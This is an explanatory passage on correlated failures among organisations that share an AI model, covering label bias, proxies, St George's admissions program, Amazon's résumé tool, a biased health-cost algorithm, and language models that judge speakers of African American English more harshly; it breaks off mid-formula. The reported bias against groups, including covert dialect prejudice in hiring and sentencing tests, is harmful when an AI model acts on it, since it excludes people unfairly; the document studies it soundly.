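# Correlated failures among organisations that share an AI model trained on past decisions

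## What a shared failure is and how organisations come to share a model

Employers, lenders, hospitals and public bodies now use software to help judge people, and at least in hiring, many buy it from the same few suppliers. A job applicant who sends one résumé to five competing firms with different owners expects each firm to assess it separately. But if all five use the same screening system with the same settings, they get the same score, and a low score can end all five applications before any recruiter has looked at them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced the problem with a similar case in *Picking on the Same Person*. They called it stylised because a vendor may customise its system for each client and a client may weigh the score against other information.

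A deployer is an organisation that uses a model to make or inform decisions about people. The model may be a foundation model, which a developer trains on broad data and many organisations then adapt to their own tasks. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the main example. The developer first trains the model on a very large amount of general data, which is called pretraining. In later stages, together called post-training, the developer shapes how the model follows instructions and makes choices. A deployer or its supplier may also train a model on historical institutional data, which are records of an institution's past decisions, such as whom it hired, lent to or treated, and the results of those decisions.

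In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan defined algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues widened the term to include similar algorithms, such as those that share training data. This wider sense is more useful now that many products run on a few foundation models. Polyculture is the opposite of monoculture: different decisions go through different algorithms.

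The worry about monoculture rests on a series of claims, any of which could be false while the others hold. Institutions excluded some people in the past, and a model that learns from their records picks up part of that exclusion. This inherited bias survives when deployers adapt the model, and it affects tasks that the records never covered. Deployers that share the model or its data then fail the same people more often than they would by chance. Failures concentrated on the same people do more harm than an equal number spread across many. One wrong decision also affects later ones, as when a refusal lengthens a spell of unemployment that the next employer counts against the applicant. If these claims are right, deployers and lawmakers need remedies that cover more than one organisation at a time. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture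 raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all and conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also helped to define the term "monoculture" as it is used in this debate.

### Bias, correlation, systemic failure and outages

People often run together four different things when they talk about an AI system failing at scale.

A biased model gives worse results to some people than to others without good reason, which can happen with a single deployer. Failures are correlated when two or more systems fail on the same cases more often than a stated baseline predicts. Under the usual baseline, each system keeps its own failure rate but fails people independently of the others. A person experiences systemic failure when every system they encounter fails them. If the failures are refusals, this is called systemic rejection. A refusal need not be a mistake. Bommasani and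 colleagues give the example of someone who wants to practise law but has not passed the bar exam, whom every law firm may rightly turn away.

Suppose, as an invented example, that three employers each refuse 40% of applicants and decide independently. Then 6.4% of people who apply to all three get three refusals, so systemic rejection can occur without correlation. Now suppose every employer is biased against the same group and refuses 50% of one half of the applicants and 30% of the other, but still chooses individuals independently within each half. The share with three refusals rises only to 7.6%. If the three employers instead use one model with one cut-off, the share is 40%. In this example, a common prejudice makes refusals coincide, but much less than a common model does.

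Organisations that share a model can also fail together without the model misjudging anyone. When a vendor's service goes down, all its customers lose it at once, and hiring stalls for anyone applying that week. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) lists outages as a risk of monoculture separate from repeated rejection. A security flaw in shared software is a similar risk, since one attack may work against every deployer that has not fixed the flaw.

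Bias has been found in practice without much coincidence in who is rejected. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies in a correspondence audit, a test that submits applications alike except for a signal of race, sex, age or another trait. They found racial discrimination that was unevenly spread, with 21% of firms accounting for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to contact. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that total rejection was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. They had to reconstruct the "applicants" by grouping résumés with the same name and traits, because the original study generally did not send an identical résumé to several positions. The data also describe biased employers, some with algorithms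 and some without, rather than one biased model. The same reasoning still applies to models, because one that disadvantages older applicants at one firm produces no shared failure if the other firms use models with different faults.

Failures can also coincide without being tied to a social group. Connor Toups and colleagues examined nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on 1.7 million data points. In every setting they studied, the systems all succeeded or all failed on the same items more often than expected, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). Counting such failures requires no information about race or sex, because a recording that every speech recogniser gets wrong counts whoever the speaker is. In one medical dataset, of skin images, the shared failures were worse for darker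 skin, so shared failures and group disparities can occur together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) applies the concern about monoculture to forecasting, using questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. If several AI models misjudge the same question there, they share a failure even though nobody has been turned away.

### Three routes to a shared model

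Organisations can come to share a model simply by buying it from the same vendor. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found that 42 models from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games, were each in use at more than one employer. Looser arrangements are probably more common. Hirevue, which sells video interviews and assessments, scores recorded interviews with 19 language models, one for each competency such as adaptability or teamwork, and lets each employer set its own thresholds. Two employers that test for the same competency may therefore start from the same score but apply different thresholds. Takeovers increase sharing, or at least make it easier. Bersin's *AI-Based Recruiting Lawsuits* lists Workday's purchases of Paradox and HiredScore, SAP's of SmartRecruiters and Outmatch's of pymetrics. Such purchases leave fewer companies owning the models, although a change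 of owner does not merge them.

Employers can also end up with the same foundation model when they buy from rival vendors. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) counts over 250 commercial AI tools for human resources, but vendors assemble these tools from parts that other firms supply, such as one firm's résumé parser, another's ranking algorithm and a third's base model. Employers generally cannot inspect the parts, so they may have no way of knowing which ones they share with other employers.

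Sharing a model does not guarantee identical answers, however. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International sent identical CVs through two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources*, and the scores varied on both. On Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Talenteria advertises ChatGPT for initial screening, though Privacy International could not establish how much the platform relies on it. Random scoring is also unfair, but it gives an applicant a separate chance at each employer. It would not remove a consistent bias in the model.

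The least visible route is through training data, since two developers with no code or customers in common may still train on much of the same material. Bommasani and colleagues hypothesised in 2022 that if deployed systems share components, whether training data or a base model, more people will be failed by every system they encounter. They cite college admissions in the United States, where the policy researcher Alex Engler found only five to ten prominent vendors of enrolment software, with markedly similar methods. One model's output can also become another's training data, so some of a model's judgements can end up in a product that never runs it. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that developers of hiring tools have begun to generate synthetic training data with large language models. Hirevue (2025) describes a mild version of this, in which it trained the tool that recommends assessments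 to employers on more than 10,000 job descriptions, supplemented with a language model's ratings that psychologists had reviewed.

### How concentrated use is

The often-cited claim that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants overstates what its source found. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues make the claim in their opening sentence and cite *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. *Hidden Workers* surveyed 2,275 executives in the US, the UK and Germany in January and February 2020. Only 63% of the employers, and 75% of those in the US, had a recruitment management system. The figures above 90% (94% for middle-skill jobs and 92% for high-skill ones) describe the use of that system to filter or rank candidates, so they can only be shares of the employers that had one. If US employers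 with the software used it at the same rate as the rest, the US figure would be roughly 70%, and only for firms with at least 50 employees, because the survey excluded smaller ones.

Other sources have repeated the number less precisely. Verdict dates the study to 2019 and reports that 90% of employers use such systems. Privacy International repeats an estimate of 90% that it takes from the World Economic Forum.

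Much of what Fuller and colleagues describe is filtering on fixed criteria such as a degree, a licence or a criminal record, so these "algorithms" were not necessarily models that had learned anything. Among employers that filtered or ranked by software, 48% screened out middle-skill candidates with a gap in employment of more than six months. Firms that apply the same rule can reject the same people without sharing a model. For example, someone who took seven months off to care for a parent could be rejected by many firms whose programs have no code or data in common.

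The other statistic is that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, use Hirevue's algorithms. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues took it from UNLEASH's *Inside HireVue's acquisition of Modern Hire* (2023), a trade-press interview with Hirevue's chief executive. But UNLEASH reported only that Hirevue and Modern Hire, the competitor it had just bought, together served over 60% of the Fortune 100. The announcement of the deal that same week, reproduced in HR Tech Feed's *HireVue Acquires Modern Hire*, put the share at "over half". Two years earlier Hirevue had claimed just over 30%, so much of the rise probably came from Modern Hire's customers. Modern Hire was known for its Virtual Job Tryouts, simulations of a role's typical tasks, which Hirevue states it scores without AI. A company counted in the 60% may therefore never have used a Hirevue model to assess anyone. A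 July 2025 press release from Hirevue (2025) still gave over 60%, and the same total of 1,150 customers as in 2023. The figure is good evidence that one supplier serves many of the largest US companies, but weak evidence of how many applicants one model judges.

Evidence on foundation models is newer and comes mostly from vendors. Many publish lists of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customers' personal data on the vendors' behalf. Lists from Greenhouse, Phenom (2026) and Eightfold's *Subprocessor Notice* (2026) give a partial view of the foundation models used in hiring software, as do Hirevue's 2026 guide for corporate buyers and Privacy International's findings on Talenteria.

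| Vendor | Language models or their suppliers | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | OpenAI, Anthropic | AI features, which users can switch off; internal support |
| Eightfold | OpenAI | Generative AI services |
| Phenom | OpenAI; Google's Gemini | Writing, messages and "screening assistance"; fraud detection on video |
| Hirevue | Meta's RoBERTa; Anthropic's Claude; OpenAI | Interview scoring; summaries and candidate chat; an automated interviewer |
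| Talenteria | OpenAI | Job adverts, emails, chatbot and initial screening |

OpenAI appears in every row. The job site Indeed also works with OpenAI on more than a dozen products, according to an interview that OpenAI published. But these five vendors are not a representative sample of the market, and a supplier's name does not show which model version a vendor uses, what instructions the vendor gives it or how many candidates' applications it handles. At Hirevue, for example, the better-known models mostly write, summarise and converse, while interview scores come from versions of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller open model that Hirevue further trained on over 1.5 million interview transcripts. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that no public survey can fully reconstruct a working recruiting system, because the training data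 and experiments are private.

Health care has better data on how many organisations use AI, but not on how many share the same model. IntuitionLabs cites a federal brief in which 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, and a journal study that found 31.5% using generative AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* covers a survey of 120 US health systems, in which 75% had at least one AI application, up from 59% a year before. Large developers are entering the market. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up* records health products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon in January 2026 and from Microsoft in March, but gives no market shares. None of these figures covers lending.

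## How a model learns exclusion from records of past decisions

A model trained on an institution's records learns to predict one item in them, called the label, from other items, called features. The developer chooses the label. In hiring, it might be whether the firm interviewed an applicant, whether it hired them or how a manager later rated them. An algorithm then finds which features best predict the label, but it has no information about why a label came out as it did. If a recruiter rejected one applicant out of prejudice and another for lack of skill, both have the same label.

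A model can learn exclusion from labels that record past decisions. It can also learn it from data with unobserved outcomes, a badly chosen label or too few examples of a group, or from features that reveal a trait the developer removed.

### Biased labels and the features that carry them

The most direct way for a model to learn exclusion is to train on past decisions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this by adding a known amount of bias to real records. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by the same average amount, and trained models to predict the altered scores from the applications. The models received no gender field. When the average change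 was 2.5 points, almost no women remained in the top-ranked 20%. The group's average original score also fell, because men with lower original scores had displaced women with higher ones.

How much bias gets through depends on how well the features reveal gender. Isley and colleagues measured this much as a correspondence audit would, by producing a male and a female version of each application and comparing the predictions. For labels altered in this way they proved that

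gap between the two versions = baseline gap + 2*b* × *r*

where *r* is the average difference between the versions in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. If the features held no trace of gender, *r* would be 0 and the added bias would vanish from the predictions. In these applications *r* was 0.91. At *b* = 2.5 the formula therefore adds about 4.6 points in men's favour, on a scale where most applicants scored between 10 and 17. The baseline was a gap of 0.64 points in women's favour.

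Proxies are features that reveal a trait removed from the data, and deleting the obvious ones only partly hides the trait. In one study, a simple model given one man's application and one woman's could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. After the researchers neutralised names, pronouns and other gendered words, it was still right 81.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that biased labels do the most damage where there are strong proxies, meaning other features that predict which group a person belongs to. They corrupted the training data in seven public datasets, tested the resulting models on untouched data, and measured the gap between groups in how often the model recognised a true positive case. In income data, where the positive cases were people earning over $50,000, relabelling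 20% of the high-earning women as low earners raised the gap between men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points. In data on reoffending and on employment, the other features predicted race much less well, and even relabelling every positive case in the disadvantaged group did not significantly change the gap. The models could not easily separate the groups, so the false labels made them miss more true positive cases in the advantaged group too.

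### Outcomes known only for the people accepted

A developer can avoid copying old decisions by predicting what happened afterwards, such as whether a borrower repaid. But a bank observes repayment only for people to whom it lent. This is the problem of selective labels, which Lakkaraju and colleagues described in 2017 with bail as their main example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes that a risk score for defendants is supposed to predict. Similarly, a bank can count the approved borrowers who defaulted, but it cannot count its mistaken refusals of people who would have repaid. Retraining the model on the bank's own decisions does not supply this missing information. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes measuring disparity among accepted people alone as naive, and warns that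 predicting the missing outcomes can also amplify bias.

Selective labels can also bias a model in favour of the excluded group, as *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) showed. Suppose an interviewer hires men who make a fair impression but only women who make an excellent one, and does not record these impressions. The women hired will tend to do better in the job than the men hired with the same qualifications on paper, so a model trained on job performance will rate women above men with matching résumés. In the paper's theory, this reversal requires selective labels, a decision-maker who discriminates out of dislike for the group, and information that the decision-maker used but that is missing from the data.

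This is a serious objection to the slogan "bias in, bias out", but it applies to only one design. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) contrasts that design with a model trained on all applicants to predict whether the human accepted them, which reproduces the prejudice. In its analysis, once the past prejudice exceeds a certain level, the firm profits more from the algorithm that reproduces it, so the profit motive would not lead the firm to abandon that algorithm. Reversal also cannot help people whom the institution never accepted at all, because it has no outcomes for them. It may also fail if the recorded outcome is itself distorted, for example because the prejudiced interviewer also writes the performance reviews.

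### Poor measures and few examples

A label can be recorded accurately and still be a poor measure of what the deployer wants to know. Arrests are a common example, since they depend on where the police patrol as well as on crime. Ceccon and colleagues note that this biases US crime data against Black citizens. The health algorithm described below had this kind of fault.

An institution that turned a group away for years may also have few or uninformative records of that group's members. For US consumer credit, *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that the random error in credit scores is about twice as large for minority consumers as for others, and that this causes roughly half of the disparities in access to credit. The error came mainly from the contents of the credit files, so a better scoring method might not be enough to fix it. In face analysis, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru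 found in 2018 that commercial systems erred on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this gap to training sets built from the faces that were easiest to find. However, Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products, so the role of the training data is an inference.

Ceccon and colleagues think the field has overrated the effect of under-representation in training data. When they removed all records of the disadvantaged group, the gap between groups widened significantly in only two of eight tests. In the income data, leaving out every woman did about as much damage as mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women. Their test on images of skin conditions also showed only a small change that was not significant, although one might expect a system to need examples of the kinds of skin it will judge.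 They warn that adding more records of a disadvantaged group can make things worse if those records have biased labels.

### A worked example with two postcodes

A small invented case shows how a proxy can turn an old gap into a larger one. Two groups are equal in size and equally qualified, but employers hired 40% of applicants from the first group and 20% from the second. Postcode X holds 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and postcode Y holds everyone else. A developer trains a model on the hiring records with postcode as the only feature. Its predicted chance of being hired is the average for each postcode:

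- X: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%
- Y: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20% = 22%

These predictions average 36.4% for the first group and 23.6% for the second, so they are less unequal than the past decisions. The harm comes from the cut-off. An employer that accepts everyone with a prediction above 30% takes all the applicants from X and none from Y, which means it accepts 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The ratio between the groups' acceptance rates rises from two to one in the past decisions to nine to one, although the model had no information about group. The ratio would stay the same if an employer had fewer places and drew lots among the applicants from X.

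Now let everyone apply to five employers.

| How the five employers decide | First group refused by all five | Second group refused by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the old hiring rates | 8% | 33% |
| Independently, at the model's acceptance rates | Under 0.01% | 59% |
| With the same model and cut-off | 10% | 90% |

For the second group, the wider gap accounts for the rise from 33% to 59%. The further rise to 90% happens because all five employers now refuse the same people. The example exaggerates the likely size of the effect, because a real model would have many more features and good qualifications would lift some applicants from Y over the cut-off.

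### St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at a London medical school, wrote a program to do the first sift of applications. According to a *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), he analysed how staff made their choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. From 1982 it did all the initial selection. Like a model trained on past decisions, the program was designed to reproduce the choices of human selectors, though it did not use machine learning in the modern sense. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

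The discrimination was discovered partly by luck. *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (Collier, 2020) recounts that in 1984 a junior administrator, William Evans, warned internally that the program discriminated, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, walked past while Evans was using the program and asked him to change the details of one applicant. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which would have led to an interview, but 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection because lower scores were better. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, went to the Commission for Racial Equality. The 18-point difference fits the Commission's findings as reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, which says that a non-European name could add 15 points and being a woman added three on average. The Commission published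 its report in February 1988, and Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988) records that the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its admissions procedures.

Only one institution used the program. As many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. The editorial stressed that the program reflected bias already in the system and added none. It also pointed out that 12% of St George's students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, and expressed concern about what was happening elsewhere. Burke and Collier had already accused several other London schools of racist and sexist selection, so an applicant could have met similar prejudice at several schools without any shared software. The program did make selection more consistent, which was one of its purposes. A prejudiced panel might still have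 let some applicants through occasionally, whereas the program applied its penalties to every form.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's tool is the better-known case, but it is harder to interpret. From 2014 a team built programs to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters, from five people familiar with the work, that the models learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. There were 500 models for different jobs and locations. They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". (Language models can pick up comparable associations from general text,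 without any hiring records.)

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool's ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral, and it edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that the model then used other proxies, but Dastin's sources said only that the edits could not rule this out. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The case involved only one employer, and it is unclear whether anyone was denied a job because of the tool. The sources said that recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The tool also worked poorly in general, often recommending unqualified people.

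The Amazon case is good evidence that a model can infer gender from ordinary words, but it does little to show which fault in the data made that harmful. People usually cite it as proof that biased hiring decisions produce biased models. However, Dastin's report does not specify the label the model was trained to predict, and the shortage of women's résumés could have been enough to bias it. Isley and colleagues suggest that if the data left out some job-relevant quality correlated with gender, words such as "women's" could have acted as a stand-in for it even if Amazon's past decisions had been fair.

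### The health-cost algorithm

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used model that was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year from a year of insurance claims, without using race. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The likely reasons include poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

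Patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

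The researchers could trace the cause because they had access, rare for outsiders, to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, and to health records for nearly 50,000 patients at one academic hospital. They also trained three new models on that hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions.

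Obermeyer and colleagues do not report how many institutions used the product, but it was many more than in the other two cases. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, gives the product's reach as 70 million people. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and got the same result, so the fault was not limited to one hospital. By industry estimates, tools of this type score 200 million Americans a year. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Hospitals could therefore have underestimated the same patients' needs even if they used different companies' models.

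### Comparison with human decision-makers

A biased algorithm may still be an improvement on the people it replaces. Among hiring studies, *Hiring as Exploration*, by Li, Raymond and Bergman, provides the best evidence for this. Using recruiting data from a Fortune 500 firm, they built a résumé screener that gives extra credit to candidates whose prospects are more uncertain, so that it recommends some candidates of kinds the firm has rarely interviewed and learns from the results. The candidates it chose were more diverse than those the firm chose and more likely to be hired. MIT Sloan reports a twofold increase in under-represented minorities interviewed. But a conventional model, trained only to predict success from past data, improved hiring rates while selecting far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Li told MIT Sloan that commercial vendors commonly use the conventional kind. The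 study also measured candidates' quality by whether the firm hired them, which is another of the firm's own decisions.

Algorithms can also be easier to correct than people. Collier had Evans rerun the St George's program with applicants' sex and race changed, which nobody can do with an interviewer's decision. For the health algorithm, we can compare doctors' corrections with a change to the algorithm itself, because doctors could correct its scores when they decided whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, hardly more than the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. When Obermeyer and colleagues and the manufacturer tried a label that combined cost with health, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

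These corrections required someone who could examine the system and someone in charge who was willing to act. A senior committee at St George's reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and the school then used it for four years. The health algorithm was already in use across the country when researchers with unusual access found its fault.

A shared model can accept more of a group at every deployer and still increase the number of people rejected by all of them. Suppose the five employers in the postcode example replace their recruiters, who accepted 20% of the second group, with a fairer model that accepts 30%. If the model accepts the same people at every employer, the share refused by all five rises from 33% to 70%. The model would have to accept 67% of the group to bring that share back down to 33%.

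## How an inherited bias reaches new tasks and survives adaptation

The admissions program at St George's scored only that school's applications, so it could disadvantage only people who applied there. A foundation model can generalise an exclusion, which means that an association it learned in one setting affects decisions that the original records never covered. Suppose a model has learned from web forums and old novels to link a way of speaking with laziness. It might then mark down a job applicant, a would-be tenant or a defendant who speaks that way, even if its training data included no hiring, letting or court records.

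This can happen because one learned representation serves many tasks. A model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it produces any output. During pretraining the model adjusts these numbers to help it predict words, and texts that people use in similar ways tend to get similar numbers. A developer who adapts the model to rank CVs or assess loan applications starts from what it has already learned, and so needs far fewer examples than one starting from nothing. But if the numbers for a dialect resemble those for descriptions of lazy people, the adapted model may treat the dialect as evidence of laziness in any task where laziness matters.

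### One cue, many decisions

Dialect makes a good test because a researcher can change it without changing what a text means. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities that a language model gave to different adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to the GPT-4 of 2023.

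The adjectives that the models linked to African American English overlapped most with those that Americans chose to describe African Americans in a 1933 study, including "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The same tweets also affected the models' answers to different questions. The models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and judged them to have lower IQs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted the defendant in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

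The verdicts are more useful as evidence that the bias generalises than as a guide to real court decisions, since no court would decide a case on one tweet and a full case file might dilute the effect. A single cue moved adjectives, jobs, IQ estimates and criminal sentences in the same direction. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialect or non-standard writing could not explain the results.

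Their account of where the prejudice came from is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Pretraining data from the web includes parodies of African American English. Developers filter out open racism and train against it afterwards, but little in either process deals with dialect. As support, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback (people's judgements of the model's answers). On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models linked to African Americans when the group was named rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For adjectives linked to the dialect, it did not change significantly, going from −1.15 to −1.03. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that both pretraining and post-training contribute. African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major pretraining datasets, partly because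 automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it disproportionately. Reward models, which score answers during post-training, also often score it lower than other text.

Newer models show the same prejudice, though not always strongly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three favoured standard English, but many of the gaps were small or moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time. The gaps generally widened when the models were shown both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Asking a model to rank job applicants against each other is similar to this side-by-side comparison. Other versions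 of LLaMA showed weaker side-by-side effects, so the size of the increase depends on the model.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the dialect in the prompt often made the side-by-side bias worse. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two results may be compatible because the earlier study asked models openly about African Americans, whereas the later one named a dialect. Post-training could have taught models to describe a racial group favourably without changing how they respond to the name of a dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. All the models it tested were biased against speakers of seven regional dialects, both in choosing adjectives and in making decisions, and labelling people as dialect speakers increased the bias more than using the dialect in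 the text did.

### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

A model can also give fair answers to direct questions about social groups while its less direct answers follow stereotypes. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with standard bias tests, which GPT-4 nearly always passed. On questions that gave too little information to choose between two people, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. They then gave eight post-trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family a word association test. The model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group labels or names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. If half the words are stereotypes of group A and half of group B, then

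bias = (share of A's words that fit A's stereotype) + (share of B's words that fit B's stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and a score of 1 means that every word followed the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 scored 1 because it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

In a second test, the models wrote short profiles of two people and then divided two roles between them. GPT-4 tended to suggest that Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings. It more often recommended people with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arab names for secretarial jobs and people with white names for executive ones. In each test, the average results across the eight models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

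When GPT-4 did both tests in a single prompt, a one-point rise in the word association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. That figure probably overstates how well word associations would predict decisions at a real employer. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the decisions to mirror the word lists, and a model that has just sorted words by group may continue the pattern. Bias was also much weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. For example, it nearly always approved when asked whether female students should study science.

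A model's bias can affect some tasks more than others. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 70 kinds of request, from mortgages to parole, and varied the person's age, sex and background. Both models' yes-or-no decisions were biased in broadly similar ways in English and Dutch, which suggests that the bias is not tied to one language. The same models showed little bias when they summarised the requests, apart from some age differences in GPT-3.5's English summaries. An organisation that uses a model only for summaries may therefore avoid much of the bias that affects another organisation using the same model for decisions.

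### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Developers do it during post-training to make a model follow instructions, and deployers or their suppliers may do it again for a particular job. If biases came mainly from fine-tuning data, deployers could avoid sharing them by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on different data.

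Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come more from pretraining or from finetuning by swapping instruction datasets between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on the dataset developers had used for it and on the other model's dataset. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They then scored each trained model on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate, and checked whether the sets of scores grouped more naturally by pretrained model or by instruction dataset.

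The models grouped better by pretrained model than by dataset. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups. Even 0.104 is a loose grouping, so two models with the same origin could still differ a good deal. The pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

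The pretrained models often showed almost no bias. For example, on a measure of the tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. Fine-tuning made the bias visible, but its direction depended on the pretrained model.

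This evidence supports the argument about historical exclusion only indirectly. Most of the 32 biases have nothing to do with social groups. OLMo and T5 also differ in both design and pretraining text, so the experiment traces the pattern to the pretrained model as a whole, not specifically to the text it learned from. If the result carries over to social biases, two employers that adapt the same model with different data would tend to share more bias than two that adapt different models with the same data.

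### Whether a deployer's fine-tuning removes the bias

A simplified case shows why further training may leave a bias untouched. Suppose a model scores applicants by *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ measures relevant experience and *x*₂ is 1 if the text contains features of a dialect and 0 if it does not. Pretraining has set *w*₂ at −2, a penalty for dialect. In standard training, each example changes *w*₂ by

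−(learning rate) × (prediction − correct label) × *x*₂

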